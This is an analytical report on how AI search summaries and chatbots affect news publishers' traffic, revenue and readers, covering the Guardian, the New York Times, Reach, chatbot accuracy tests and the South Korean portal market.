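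The kinds of article that lost visits also suggest that AI caused some of the loss. In quarterly figures for British publishers, Press Gazette reported that Google referrals fell by 52% for how-to articles on finance and business and by 54% for those on food and drink, but rose by 4% for opinion pieces. AI Overviews appear on most searches that begin with "how", whereas a drop in public interest in news would not have hit recipes hardest. Ordinary news reports, which brought in more visits than everything else combined, lost only 4%. That is reassuring for newspapers, though a loss of 4% in one quarter would add up if it continued.

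Chatbots might be taking searches away from Google, which would reduce visits to publishers even if Google's results stayed the same. So far they seem to have taken few. About 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, according to Similarweb data in Southern (2026), *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*. Shi and colleagues found that people made fewer conventional searches after they started using ChatGPT, but those people may have been changing their habits anyway. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts, existing users used the chatbot more, but there was no detectable overall change in their conventional searches. Searches did fall in households that had searched less to begin with.

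If people move from Google to chatbots, publishers will get much less traffic. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another site, and sites that rely on advertising got a smaller share of those visits than of visits from Google. Chartbeat found that chatbots supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views at the end of 2025, even though referrals from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year.

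The best evidence that causes outside search contributed to the loss is that visits from other sources have fallen too. Search visits to the 50 biggest American sites dropped by 42% between July 2024 and July 2026, while all visits dropped by 37%. Search accounted for about 32% of visits at the start, so visits from everywhere else must have fallen by roughly 35%. Those include visits from newsletters and from people typing in a newspaper's address, which AI Overviews can't directly prevent.

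Several things could have reduced those other visits. July 2024 was an exceptional month for news, and some people now avoid the news because it depresses them. Others watch it on social video or follow individual journalists, and visits to Substack, which hosts many of those journalists' newsletters, nearly tripled in three years. Publishers have put up paywalls that turn casual readers away. Referrals from Facebook have also halved since 2019, and those from X have fallen by 65% since Elon Musk bought it, according to Stacked Marketer's *Does AI hurt search traffic… or not?*.

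Some of these changes began before AI Overviews existed. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google introduced the summaries only in the last of those three years.

Search visits fell by 42%, while other visits fell by 35%. Search visits therefore ended up about 11% lower than if they had fallen at the same rate as the rest. This could be a rough estimate of how much search traffic the big sites lost to changes in search over two years, but it may be too low. If AI answers prevent someone's first visit to the Guardian, they also prevent any later visits that person would have made directly, and that loss is counted under direct visits. The warning in Seoul was about a similar loss. It would probably take years to show up fully, though, so it is unlikely to explain most of a 35% fall in two years.

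### A rough estimate of AI's share

The first experiment implies that AI Overviews cut clicks by about 16% if they go from appearing on no searches to about 40%. Google had introduced the summaries in the US six months before Chartbeat's year began, so some searches already showed them. If they went from 10% of searches to 40% during that year, clicks would have fallen by about 12%. Based on these two estimates, AI Overviews would account for between a third and a half of Chartbeat's 33% worldwide fall. AI Mode and chatbots would add to that.

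The same calculation gives a different result for the largest newspapers. Search visits to the biggest American sites fell by 16 or 17% in the year to July 2026, so a 12% effect would account for most of that decline.

All of this assumes that people looking for news see AI summaries as often as everyone else, but they may see them less often. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 7.5% of political searches. At that rate, a newspaper would lose about 3% of its clicks from political searches to the summaries, and nearly all of the fall in that traffic would have another cause. It would lose a much larger share of its clicks on health advice and recipes. AI's share of the loss at the Guardian and the New York Times therefore depends mostly on which of their articles people used to find through Google, and the two papers know that far better than any outside researcher does.

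## What does a newspaper lose when a reader does not visit?

A lost visit costs a newspaper very little that day, perhaps a cent or two in advertising. Most people who arrive from a search never pay for anything, but newspapers funded by their readers need a steady supply of the few who eventually do.

### From a first visit to a payment

In Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*, Kopit Levien said the New York Times Company gives away a lot of its work because otherwise it couldn't "bring in the next subscribers". She explained that people try something, come to like it and need time to make a habit of it before they subscribe. The company needs "many tens of millions of people who do not yet pay" but who regularly read, watch or play what it makes, she said.

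A first visit brings in only advertising money. If the reader returns, the newspaper sells more advertising and has more chances to ask for an email address or offer an account. Once it has either, it can reach that person without Google. Five or six million people open the Times' morning newsletter every day, according to Kopit Levien. Some people on such lists later subscribe or contribute. Most of the money comes from renewals, because a subscriber who stays five years pays five times as much as one who leaves after the first.

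When an AI answer replaces a reader's first visit, the newspaper immediately loses the advertising revenue from that visit and the chance to ask for an email address. If the reader would have gone on to subscribe, it also loses that income, but only from the time the subscription would have started, which could be months or years later. The loss of renewals follows after that. Nobody at the newspaper can see this happening because it has no record of people who never visited.

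The Times' app doesn't yet do much to replace those lost first visits. Kopit Levien said most of the app's users are already subscribers and the company is only starting to make it useful to potential subscribers. Newcomers mostly have to find the Times somewhere else first, such as through search.

Regular readers are also valuable to advertisers. Subscribers see many of the Times' ads because they do much of the reading. Brooker (2026) reports in *Guardian boosted online ad revenue by simplifying process and sharing reader data* that the Guardian increased its revenue from selling advertising space by 21%, partly by sharing data about its readers with advertisers. A newspaper has much less data about someone who reads one article and leaves.

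### Contributions and subscriptions

Viner told the congress in Marseille that the Guardian's digital reader revenue had grown from zero to £125 million a year in a decade, Tobitt reported. She said a contribution is "not a transaction, it's a choice", and that this had proved more resilient than a paywall. But she also said that only "a very small percentage of regular readers" give money, according to GXpress. The Guardian therefore needs many regular readers for each one who pays.

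The New York Times sells a bundled subscription to news, games, recipes, sports coverage from The Athletic and product reviews from Wirecutter. About half of its 11 games are free, and tens of millions of people play them every day, so it can reach future subscribers through puzzles as well as articles.

The table compares the two businesses. The Guardian's figures come mainly from *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation* (Ponsford, 2026). Most of the Times's figures come from *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026) and *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026).

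| | The Guardian | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to March 2026 | July to September 2026 |
| Total revenue | £282m | $768.5m |
| Digital revenue from readers | £126m (45% of total) | $421.3m (55% of total) |
| Growth in that revenue over a year | 17% | 14.6% |
| People who pay regularly | 1.4m digital supporters | 13.76m subscribers, 13.22m of them digital-only |
| Share of revenue from advertising | About 25% (US operation only) | About 15% (digital advertising only, April to June) |

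The Guardian's advertising share comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which put donations at 70.7% of the American operation's revenue. The Times's 15% is the $114 million of digital advertising that PPC Land reported, divided by the quarter's total revenue of $762.5 million, from StockStory's *The New York Times's (NYSE:NYT) Q2 CY2026 Sales Top Estimates* (2026). Including print advertising would raise that percentage.

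The Times' digital revenue works out at about $130 a year per subscriber. The Guardian's supporters pay at most about £95 a year on average, because the £126 million includes one-off gifts. According to Ponsford (2025), in *Guardian reports bumper year for digital reader revenue*, some pay much less, since the basic contribution in 2025 was £4 a month. Paying £12 a month also removed the pop-up appeals for support.

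The Guardian probably depends more than the New York Times on new readers who arrive from search. Similarweb estimates that search brought about 36% of the Guardian's American visits in July 2026, compared with roughly 30% for the 50 biggest news sites combined. About 500,000 of its 1.4 million supporters live in the US, and few of them are likely to have discovered it at a newsstand. It has a cooking app, Feast, but nothing that attracts as many new readers as the Times's game Wordle.

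The Guardian is safer in one respect, though. Its supporters could already read the articles for free, so an AI summary doesn't take away their reason for giving. A Times subscriber who pays for access to the news might decide that a chatbot is good enough and cancel. The bundle gives the Times some protection, because a chatbot is a poor substitute for a puzzle that friends all solve on the same day. Recipes look more vulnerable. When Stratechery's interviewer pointed out that ChatGPT will supply a recipe on request, Kopit Levien replied that people had tested all 25,000 of the Times' recipes.

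### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper gets 1,000,000 visits a year from search and earns $20 in advertising for every 1,000 of them. One visit in 1,000 eventually leads to a subscription at $130 a year, and a quarter of subscribers cancel each year. All these numbers are invented except the $130, which is roughly what the Times' digital subscribers pay.

At these rates, search supplies 1,000 new subscribers a year. The number of subscribers who came from search levels off at 4,000, because at that point 1,000 of them cancel each year. Those 4,000 pay $520,000 a year, while advertising on the search visits brings in $20,000.

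Now suppose search visits drop by a third and never recover. The newspaper gains about 667 subscribers a year from search instead of 1,000, and a quarter still cancel. For simplicity, this example counts everyone subscribed at the end of a year as having paid for the full year.

| Time since the drop | Subscribers who came from search | Advertising income lost that year | Subscription income lost that year |
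|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3,667 | $6,700 | $43,000 |
| 2 years | 3,417 | $6,700 | $76,000 |
| 5 years | 2,983 | $6,700 | $132,000 |
| Eventually | 2,667 | $6,700 | $173,000 |

The advertising loss reaches its full size in the first year, while the subscription loss grows to four times its initial size. The newspaper could easily miss the early damage. After a year it has 8% fewer subscribers from search, and a 9% price rise would make up for the lost income.

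The conversion rate matters most here, and it is a guess. If only one visit in 10,000 led to a subscription, the eventual loss of subscription income would be about $17,000 a year. The people who stop visiting may also be unusually unlikely to pay, such as those who only want to know whether a bill passed. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews did not mainly remove hasty visits, which is some evidence against this, but people who spend longer on a page are not necessarily more willing to subscribe. AI also probably caused only part of the fall of about a third that many publishers have seen, so it would be responsible for only part of the loss in the table.

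### Why are both newspapers growing?

The most obvious objection to the warning is that both newspapers are doing well. The Times' website seems to get fewer visits than it did a year ago, yet the company gained 1.5 million subscribers in the year to June and another 420,000 digital subscribers from July to September. *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026) reports that the company's revenue per digital subscriber rose by only 1.4% over the year to that quarter. Most of the growth in subscription revenue therefore came from new subscribers, which a shortage of newcomers should have prevented.

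The Guardian's news operation has record revenue. The Guardian plans to create about 55 jobs in Britain, the US and Australia, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Guardian to create 55 jobs in digital and global push*. It still spends more than it earns, by £25 million in the year to March 2025, but it has a £1.35 billion endowment to cover the gap. The Financial Times also had record revenue, of £566 million in 2025, and about 3.5 million people pay for its journalism and events, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*.

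One reply is that loyal readers are hiding the loss of future ones, as in the worked example. The Guardian's accounts slightly support this. The paper gained 116,000 regular supporters (9%) in the year to March 2026, down from a gain of 150,000 (13%) the year before. Revenue rose faster than the number of supporters, so much of the growth must have come from larger payments or one-off gifts. But Donald Trump's re-election probably led many Americans to contribute in the earlier year, and there may have been fewer such events since.

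The Times' results are harder to reconcile with a hidden loss. It gained 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter, slightly fewer than the 460,000 of a year earlier, but its second-quarter gain of 280,000 beat the previous year's 230,000. To reach its goal of 15 million subscribers by the end of 2027, it needs to add about 250,000 a quarter, fewer than it has gained in any of the last five. These figures are net of cancellations, so a fall in cancellations could hide a fall in new subscribers. But someone who believes in a hidden loss could use that explanation to dismiss good results for years. Counting first-time subscribers by how they found the newspaper would settle the question much sooner.

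Even so, some investors are uneasy. *New York Times Down 7.5% After Warning Subscription Revenue Will Slow* (Katz, 2026) reports that the Times' shares fell 7.5% in August after the company warned of slower growth in subscription revenue. Kopit Levien faced several questions about AI when she presented the next results in November. But slower growth could have many causes, and digital subscription revenue still grew 14.6% that quarter.

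The Times looks most exposed at Wirecutter, its product-review site. Wirecutter earns a commission when readers buy things through its links, so it can make money from a first-time visitor. Owen writes that AI is reducing Wirecutter's search traffic and that the site is looking for other sources of income. Yet its commissions rose in the third quarter, so even at Wirecutter, income has not yet fallen along with search traffic.

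Both newspapers are growing, which is good evidence that AI search has not done them serious financial harm so far. Their growth is weaker evidence of how they will do over the next five years, particularly for the Guardian, which has fewer other ways to reach new readers.

### Publishers that depend on volume

Another reply to the objection is that AI search hurts lesser-known publishers first, and the Guardian and the Times are among the last to feel it. Chartbeat's finding that the smallest sites lost the most search traffic fits this. However, the clearest financial evidence comes from a large company, Reach, which owns the Mirror, the Express and dozens of local titles in Britain and Ireland. Much of its digital income depends on how many pages people open.

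Page views on Reach's sites fell by 40% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and digital revenue fell by 11.4% to £54.2 million. In its half-year report, Reach (2026) blamed "lower referral volumes, mainly from Google". Income it describes as sensitive to volume fell by 16.2%, much less than page views. The lost page views were probably worth less than average, or Reach got better prices for the rest.

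Reach's print revenue fell by £16 million over the same period and its digital revenue by £7 million, so print accounted for about 70% of the decline. AI search can hardly have caused the fall in print revenue. Adjusted operating profit fell by only 4%, because Reach cut its costs by 10%.

Tobitt (2026) reported in *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* that Reach announced further cuts in September, with plans to remove about 220 editorial jobs and create 60 new ones. The new jobs are meant to bring in subscriptions, produce longer videos and attract loyal readers. The company will now judge itself mainly by how long people actively spend with its journalism instead of by page views. It also planned to close three online-only local sites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo.

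David Higgerson, Reach's chief content officer, did not blame those closures directly on search. He said Reach was the leading publisher in almost all its local markets, even after the year's fall in page views, but not in those three. This supports part of the reply, since a shortage of visits need not close a site by itself, but it can lead a company to give up on the places where its brand is weakest.

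The loss can be large for journalism about what to buy. The British audience of Tom's Guide, a technology site owned by the British magazine publisher Future, has fallen by 55% since before AI Overviews launched, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews*. Future's pretax profit fell by 67% to £18.4 million in the six months to March, and its revenue fell by 7.7%, according to Alliance News' *Future holds guidance as interim earnings fall on hit to advertising* (2026). That profit covers the whole company, including the price-comparison site Go Compare, so it does not measure AI's effect on Tom's Guide.

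Business Insider is cutting about a quarter of its staff and reorganising around individual journalists. Stanciuc (2026), in *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*, links the decision to AI answers eroding its search traffic. AI may not be the whole explanation, since the decline seems to have begun before AI Overviews. Executives announcing job cuts may also find it more comfortable to blame Google than their own earlier decision to rely on it.

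Some publishers less famous than the Times have coped. The Independent, which stopped printing in 2016, doubled its revenue in six years to a record £55 million in 2025. It credits video, AI, e-commerce and growth in the US with making it less reliant on Google (Tobitt, 2026, *Independent doubles revenue in six years to reach £55m*). Newsquest, which publishes local papers across Britain, increased its profit in 2025 and had 159,000 online subscribers, although its revenue fell (Brooker, 2026, *Newsquest grows profit as online subscribers rise to 159,000*). Local papers can evidently persuade people to pay for them directly.

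However, both sets of accounts stop at the end of 2025, and conditions have since worsened for at least one competitor. Reach's digital revenue fell 8.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14.5% in the second.

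## What do readers lose or gain?

Someone who reads an AI answer instead of an article usually saves time, and most answers to simple questions about the news are now correct. But readers can't easily tell which answers are wrong, and they often don't learn who did the reporting. If enough people stop visiting newspaper sites, there could be less reporting, even for people who never use AI.

### Who gets news from chatbots?

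About 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week in early 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The polling company YouGov ran the survey online in 48 markets in January and February. According to the institute's *Methodology*, online samples like this one tend to miss older and poorer people, and the samples in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent only younger English speakers.

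Use of chatbots for news doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain, but the survey found no increase in the US, Britain, France or Germany. Many readers of the Guardian and the New York Times are in Britain and the US, so a shift to chatbots probably explains little of the recent changes in their traffic there.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 17% of the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news. People who use chatbots for news also tend to be keen on news already. Among those the institute calls "news lovers", who are very interested in news and follow it several times a day, 18% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day.

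Asked for their reasons, 42% of these users said they wanted more depth or explanation, and 39% said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting news. The most common use was asking a follow-up question. A third said they ask chatbots how reliable a news source is, and a newspaper can hardly give readers that assessment of itself.

Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. Simon and two colleagues report in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) that 57% of people in a later survey of nine countries, including Britain and the US, had seen or used an AI-written answer in a search engine in the previous week. Those answers could have been about anything, so the figure doesn't show how many people get news this way. But it suggests that the warning in Seoul concerns Google's results page at least as much as ChatGPT.

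People mostly use AI because it is convenient. In the nine countries, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using it, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Still, 72% of those who used it for news trusted the answers. The Digital News Report gives a much lower figure. It found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and the lower figure may include people who don't use chatbots for news.

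### What does the 4% click rate measure?

A widely repeated figure makes chatbot users seem far less interested in sources than they say they are. 김 (2026) wrote in a June ZDNet Korea column, *'클릭률 4%'의 경고, AI가 해체하는 뉴스 생태계* ("The warning of a '4% click rate': AI is dismantling the news ecosystem"), that people click on only 4% of the publisher links chatbots show them, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* used the 4% similarly, as the share of chatbot users who regularly open the original sources.

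The 4% who said they "always or often" click through from a chatbot to news sources are a share of all survey respondents in 27 markets, including people who never use a chatbot. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the figure could not have been higher than 9%.

Out of 1,000 respondents, about 90 used chatbots for news, and 40 of them said they always or often clicked through. Press Gazette gives the exact share as 42%. The figure for search is higher mainly because far more people use search engines to find news.

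The 42% isn't a click rate either, because it relies on people's memory of their own behaviour, and they may like to think that they check sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey for a British publishers' association in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. In Shi, Gu and Zhu's browsing data, which cover ChatGPT sessions on every subject, users visited other sites after only 5.4% of sessions. All three figures could be right, since someone who often checks a news story may never open a link when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

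김 also wrote that chatbot users click only to verify facts and check sources. In the survey, however, their most common reason was wanting more detail, given by 51% of those who click, compared with 59% of people who click from search. Chatbot users were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the news, so a newspaper that publishes its documents and explains how it got a story gives them a reason to visit.

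### How accurate are the answers?

The best-known test, now old, is a 2025 study organised by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave, in 14 languages, to questions about the news, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

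In EBU (2025), the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. The 45% figure therefore includes answers that had no major accuracy problem.

Gemini did much worse than the other three assistants, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The answers date from May and June 2025, and companies have since replaced the models that produced them. But the EBU was still citing the overall figure of 45% in July 2026, when it called for AI companies to be held accountable for accuracy, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect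 public service media* (2026).

The most useful test of newer models is Suzgun, Shen and colleagues' *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). Over 14 days that February, they turned new articles from six regional BBC News services into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a place, a date or a number. They put every question to six chatbots that could search the web, usually within a day of the article's publication.

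The best four chatbots answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, although the researchers had used it to write the questions, which may have helped it slightly. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85%. These scores overstate accuracy in ordinary use because each question came with five possible answers, which readers don't supply when they ask about the news. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day test in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. The strongest models lost 11 to 13 percentage points.

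Suzgun and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could find one fact, while the journalists in the EBU's study also judged sourcing and context. An answer can give the right number and still leave a misleading impression. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

More than 70% of the errors in the February test happened because the chatbots found the wrong source or nothing useful. When they found the right article, they nearly always answered correctly. Accuracy was 79% for the Hindi service, compared with 89 to 91% for the other five. One question came from a Hindi article that put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the chatbots answered from English pages that put it at 10 to 12%. Someone who reads only Hindi would have had little chance of noticing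 that the answer came from different sources.

Chatbots also had trouble with questions that contained a mistake. When the researchers changed a detail of a real event, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, depending on the chatbot. One chatbot accepted the false detail 64% of the time, more often than any other.

Another test, by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, seems to contradict this. It used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled the monastery, and every chatbot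 caught the falsehood.

The results are probably compatible. Journalists had reported who shelled the monastery, so a chatbot that searched the web could find a correction, but nobody publishes a correction of a date that one reader has misremembered. In NPR's test, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, which is worrying because so many people see them without choosing to.

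Tests of longer answers show higher error rates. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This conflicts less with the 90% scores than it seems to, because longer answers make more claims that could be wrong. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, it has about a 40% chance of containing an error.

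*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, found fewer problems. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions, on British subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. It found that many of the answers were accurate and that none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented an old policy as current, or applied a rule from one part of the UK to the whole country. A reader could lose money or miss a deadline because of an error like that, even if the rest of the answer was excellent.

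### Whose reporting is it?

Readers can check an answer only if they know where it came from. In the February test, the researchers told the chatbots to cite their sources, and the chatbots gave at least one link in 85 to 98% of their answers. But chatbots that cited sources more often weren't noticeably more accurate. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

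The links also rarely led to the BBC, although every question came from one of its articles. GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, and Grok 4 did in 28.5%. The BBC asks many AI crawlers not to access its site, so a low figure may mean that a company is complying. Even then, a reader can learn something a BBC reporter found out and not see the BBC's name.

Publishers often describe this as a loss of trust. Luis Jiménez of the EBU said in July that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible, which prevents newsrooms from keeping or building trust. A British publishers' association also says that people trust AI answers only as much as the news brands they cite (Reeves, 2026, *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*). The association has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, a citation can make a wrong answer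 more convincing, and readers may then blame the newspaper for an error it didn't make.

Emily Bell, a former head of digital content at the Guardian, calls trust one of the most unreliable measures of journalism's quality in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Trust Trap*. She argues that people's trust follows feelings more than facts, so when a populist government attacks a newspaper, trust in it falls however good its reporting is. American trust in the media rose slightly this year, mostly because Republicans became less distrustful. That probably has more to do with politics than with better reporting.

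If Bell is right, publishers can't show that readers are worse off just by pointing out that readers trust newspapers more than chatbots. Low trust in AI among people who don't use it is equally weak evidence that its answers are bad. Accuracy tests are better evidence on both questions.

Knowing which newspaper published a story is useful even to a reader who doesn't trust that paper. A reader who knows that a story came from the Guardian can allow for its liberal outlook, complain to its editors or look for a correction. This is much harder with a paragraph that a chatbot has put together from several sites. Different chatbots also rely on different sites, so two people who ask the same question may get accounts from different newsrooms without realising it.

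### What readers gain

AI answers are often better for the reader than the website visits they replace. Someone who wants to know whether a bill passed can find out without a cookie notice, a video advertisement or eight paragraphs of background. Someone who didn't understand an article can ask what a term means as many times as necessary. In October, 160 journalists, technologists and others met in Hamburg to discuss the future of news. *Newsgeist 2026* (Dungee, 2026) reports that one participant said AI Overviews and chatbots had made the internet better for consumers.

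Some evidence suggests that people learn about as much from chatbots as from search. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared people who researched political issues with chatbots and people who used internet search. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. This held on all four issues, even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive. The result counts against the fear that chatbots leave people misinformed.

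Translation could help readers even more. A third of people who get news from chatbots say they use them partly to have it in their preferred language. Someone in Seoul who doesn't read English can ask about a Guardian investigation and get the main findings in Korean. The poor results for Hindi are a reason for caution, but they came from chatbots that failed to find the right article. Translating an article the reader has already found is easier.

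The claim that AI brings news to people who avoid news sites has less support. People who use chatbots for news mostly follow the news closely already. Only 7% of those who are not very interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 19% of those who are extremely interested. AI summaries in search results may reach less interested people, since nobody has to seek them out. But Google rarely shows these summaries for political searches, and the surveys don't show whether people who avoid the news learn much from them.

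### Could there be less reporting for everyone?

Publishers' broadest argument is that using AI search could suit each reader but leave the public worse informed. AI answers depend on reporting, but readers who never come across a newspaper stop supporting it, so newsrooms shrink and the answers eventually get worse too. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

AI answers clearly depend on reporting, at least for recent events. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, the accuracy of the chatbots they tested fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, where blind guessing would have scored 20%. However, the chatbots don't depend on any particular newspaper. GPT-5 and Claude answered most of the questions correctly while almost never citing the BBC, because they found the facts on other sites. Some of those sites may have done their own reporting and others may have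 copied the BBC, but the test doesn't show which.

The Guardian and the New York Times depend on readers to fund their reporting, and get about half of their revenue from readers online. But in the 20 countries where the Reuters Institute tracks payment, only 17% of people pay for online news. The other 83% benefited from reporting that somebody else paid for long before AI search. Public broadcasters such as the BBC need voters to think they are worth funding, but don't need readers to subscribe.

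The weakest part of the newspapers' argument is the claim that people who don't come across a newspaper stop supporting it, though this is plausible, especially for the Guardian. Almost half of the people who pay for news say they do so partly because of their values, such as wanting to support journalism, and they are unlikely to feel that way about a newspaper they have never noticed. The Reuters Institute expects it to become harder to increase reader revenue as fewer people visit news sites. Simon also reports that people who get information from AI say they use news less, and search engines less still.

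But none of this shows that AI answers make people less likely to pay for news. The share of people who pay for news didn't fall this year, and both newspapers are still gaining paying readers. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow people with and without AI answers for several years and record who subscribes. The experiments on AI Overviews and AI Mode lasted only a week or two.

The prediction is harder to make because the people who use chatbots most for news include news lovers, who are the readers most willing to pay. They already know the newspapers, so they may keep their subscriptions and use AI as well. If they did cancel, publishers would lose their best customers first. Young people who have never had a newspaper habit are a different problem, because they have no subscription to cancel.

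The final step, from lost income to less reporting, is easier to believe. Reach has cut editorial jobs as its page views have fallen, although its print business was shrinking too. Other income, including payments from AI companies, could replace some of the loss. These companies need fresh reporting to answer questions about the news, but each would prefer its competitors to pay for it.

Readers would probably notice the damage last in national politics, where dozens of newsrooms report the same vote. In the February test, chatbots already failed most often on local details and on people few outlets had covered. A BBC article contained those facts, but the chatbots didn't find it. If a town's only reporter loses their job, nobody will write the article, and a chatbot may use last year's news to answer a question about the town council.

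## How does the warning apply to South Korea?

South Koreans are more likely to look up news on Naver than on Google. Naver is a portal, which combines a search engine with news, shopping, maps and other services. It has more than 60% of the Korean portal search market, according to *AI 검색 확산에도 포털은 네이버 독주* (변, 2026). Koreans have read much of their news on portals for about twenty years, so their newspapers lost a lot of direct contact with readers before AI search existed. South Korea, where the warning was given, is therefore a useful test of how newspapers fare without that contact.

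### Reading the news on Naver

Google's ordinary results send people to the newspaper's site, but Naver can show the whole article on its own pages, beside articles from rival papers. Readers see which newspaper wrote the article but stay on Naver, so the newspaper learns little about who they are and can't easily ask them to subscribe.

Naver first decides which outlets to carry. According to the Reuters Institute's *South Korea*, admission directly affects an outlet's traffic, influence and advertising revenue. A committee that Naver launched in 2015 reviewed applicants until 2023, when it stopped work amid allegations of political bias. Nobody then assessed new outlets or policed bad ones until Naver started a restructured committee in February 2026. Once an outlet is admitted, Naver's software largely chooses which of its articles each person sees.

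Publishers get traffic and syndication fees in return, according to asiae.co.kr's April column *Reporters' Legwork Reduced to Free Data*. Syndication fees pay for the right to republish articles, so a newspaper can earn money from readers who never visit its site. The columnist complained that Korean publishers were paying more attention to Naver's new review system than to AI companies. That may have been sensible, because losing a place on Naver would hurt many of them immediately, while the harm from ChatGPT is slower and less certain.

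Kim Hak-jae, a journalist at the public broadcaster KBS, said at a seminar in October that AI now threatened publishers' position as distributors of news as well as producers, according to NewsTomato's *뉴스룸의 빨라지는 AX 속도* (2026). A newspaper that reaches most of its readers through Naver had already lost much of its role as a distributor.

Naver is also becoming an AI search service. It shows AI summaries in its results, and in June it planned to open AI Tab, its conversational search, to all users. If people are satisfied with those answers, publishers could lose readers on Naver's pages as well as on their own. They would then earn less from the old arrangement too, unless Naver also paid for the articles behind its answers.

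### What the surveys found

Portals are still the most widely used source of news in South Korea, ahead of television, social media and print. But the share of people who use them for news has fallen every year since 2021, the Reuters Institute reports, citing the Korea Press Foundation. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so AI can't have started the decline. Online video is a more likely cause, since news consumption on video platforms more than doubled in the latest year.

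Lee Sung-kyu, who runs Bluedot AI, presented Korean cases in which news visits from search had fallen by 30 to 50% in a year, according to NewsTomato's *인터넷 언론 생존 해법* (2026). Individual cases can't show what happened to a typical publisher, and a newspaper whose readers stay on Naver has fewer search visits to lose.

The table compares South Korea with the averages in the Digital News Report 2026.

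| | South Korea | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news each week | 14% | 10% |
| Chatbot news users who always or often click through to the source | 56% | 42% (27 markets) |
| The same people as a share of all respondents | 8% | 4% (27 markets) |
| Pay for online news | 19% | 17% (20 countries) |
| Trust most news most of the time | 30% | 37% |
| Sometimes or often avoid the news | 29% | 42% |

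Chatbot use for news in South Korea doubled in a year to 14%. The share who click through, 56%, is the highest of the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked the question, and more than twice Denmark's 26%. If that figure is accurate, Korean publishers have less to fear from chatbots than publishers in most other markets.

The survey had about 2,000 respondents in each market, so roughly 280 Koreans used chatbots for news, and about 157 of them said they always or often clicked through. With a group that small, chance could easily move the figure by six percentage points in either direction. That isn't enough to explain a gap of 14 points from the average, but the highest result among 27 countries is probably due partly to chance.

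There may also be real reasons for the high figure. The Reuters Institute describes Korean chatbot users as especially engaged. They most often ask chatbots for the latest news, whereas in most countries the most common use is asking follow-up questions. Requests for the latest news tend to produce several stories with links, similar to Naver's news page, where Koreans have had years of practice at picking articles.

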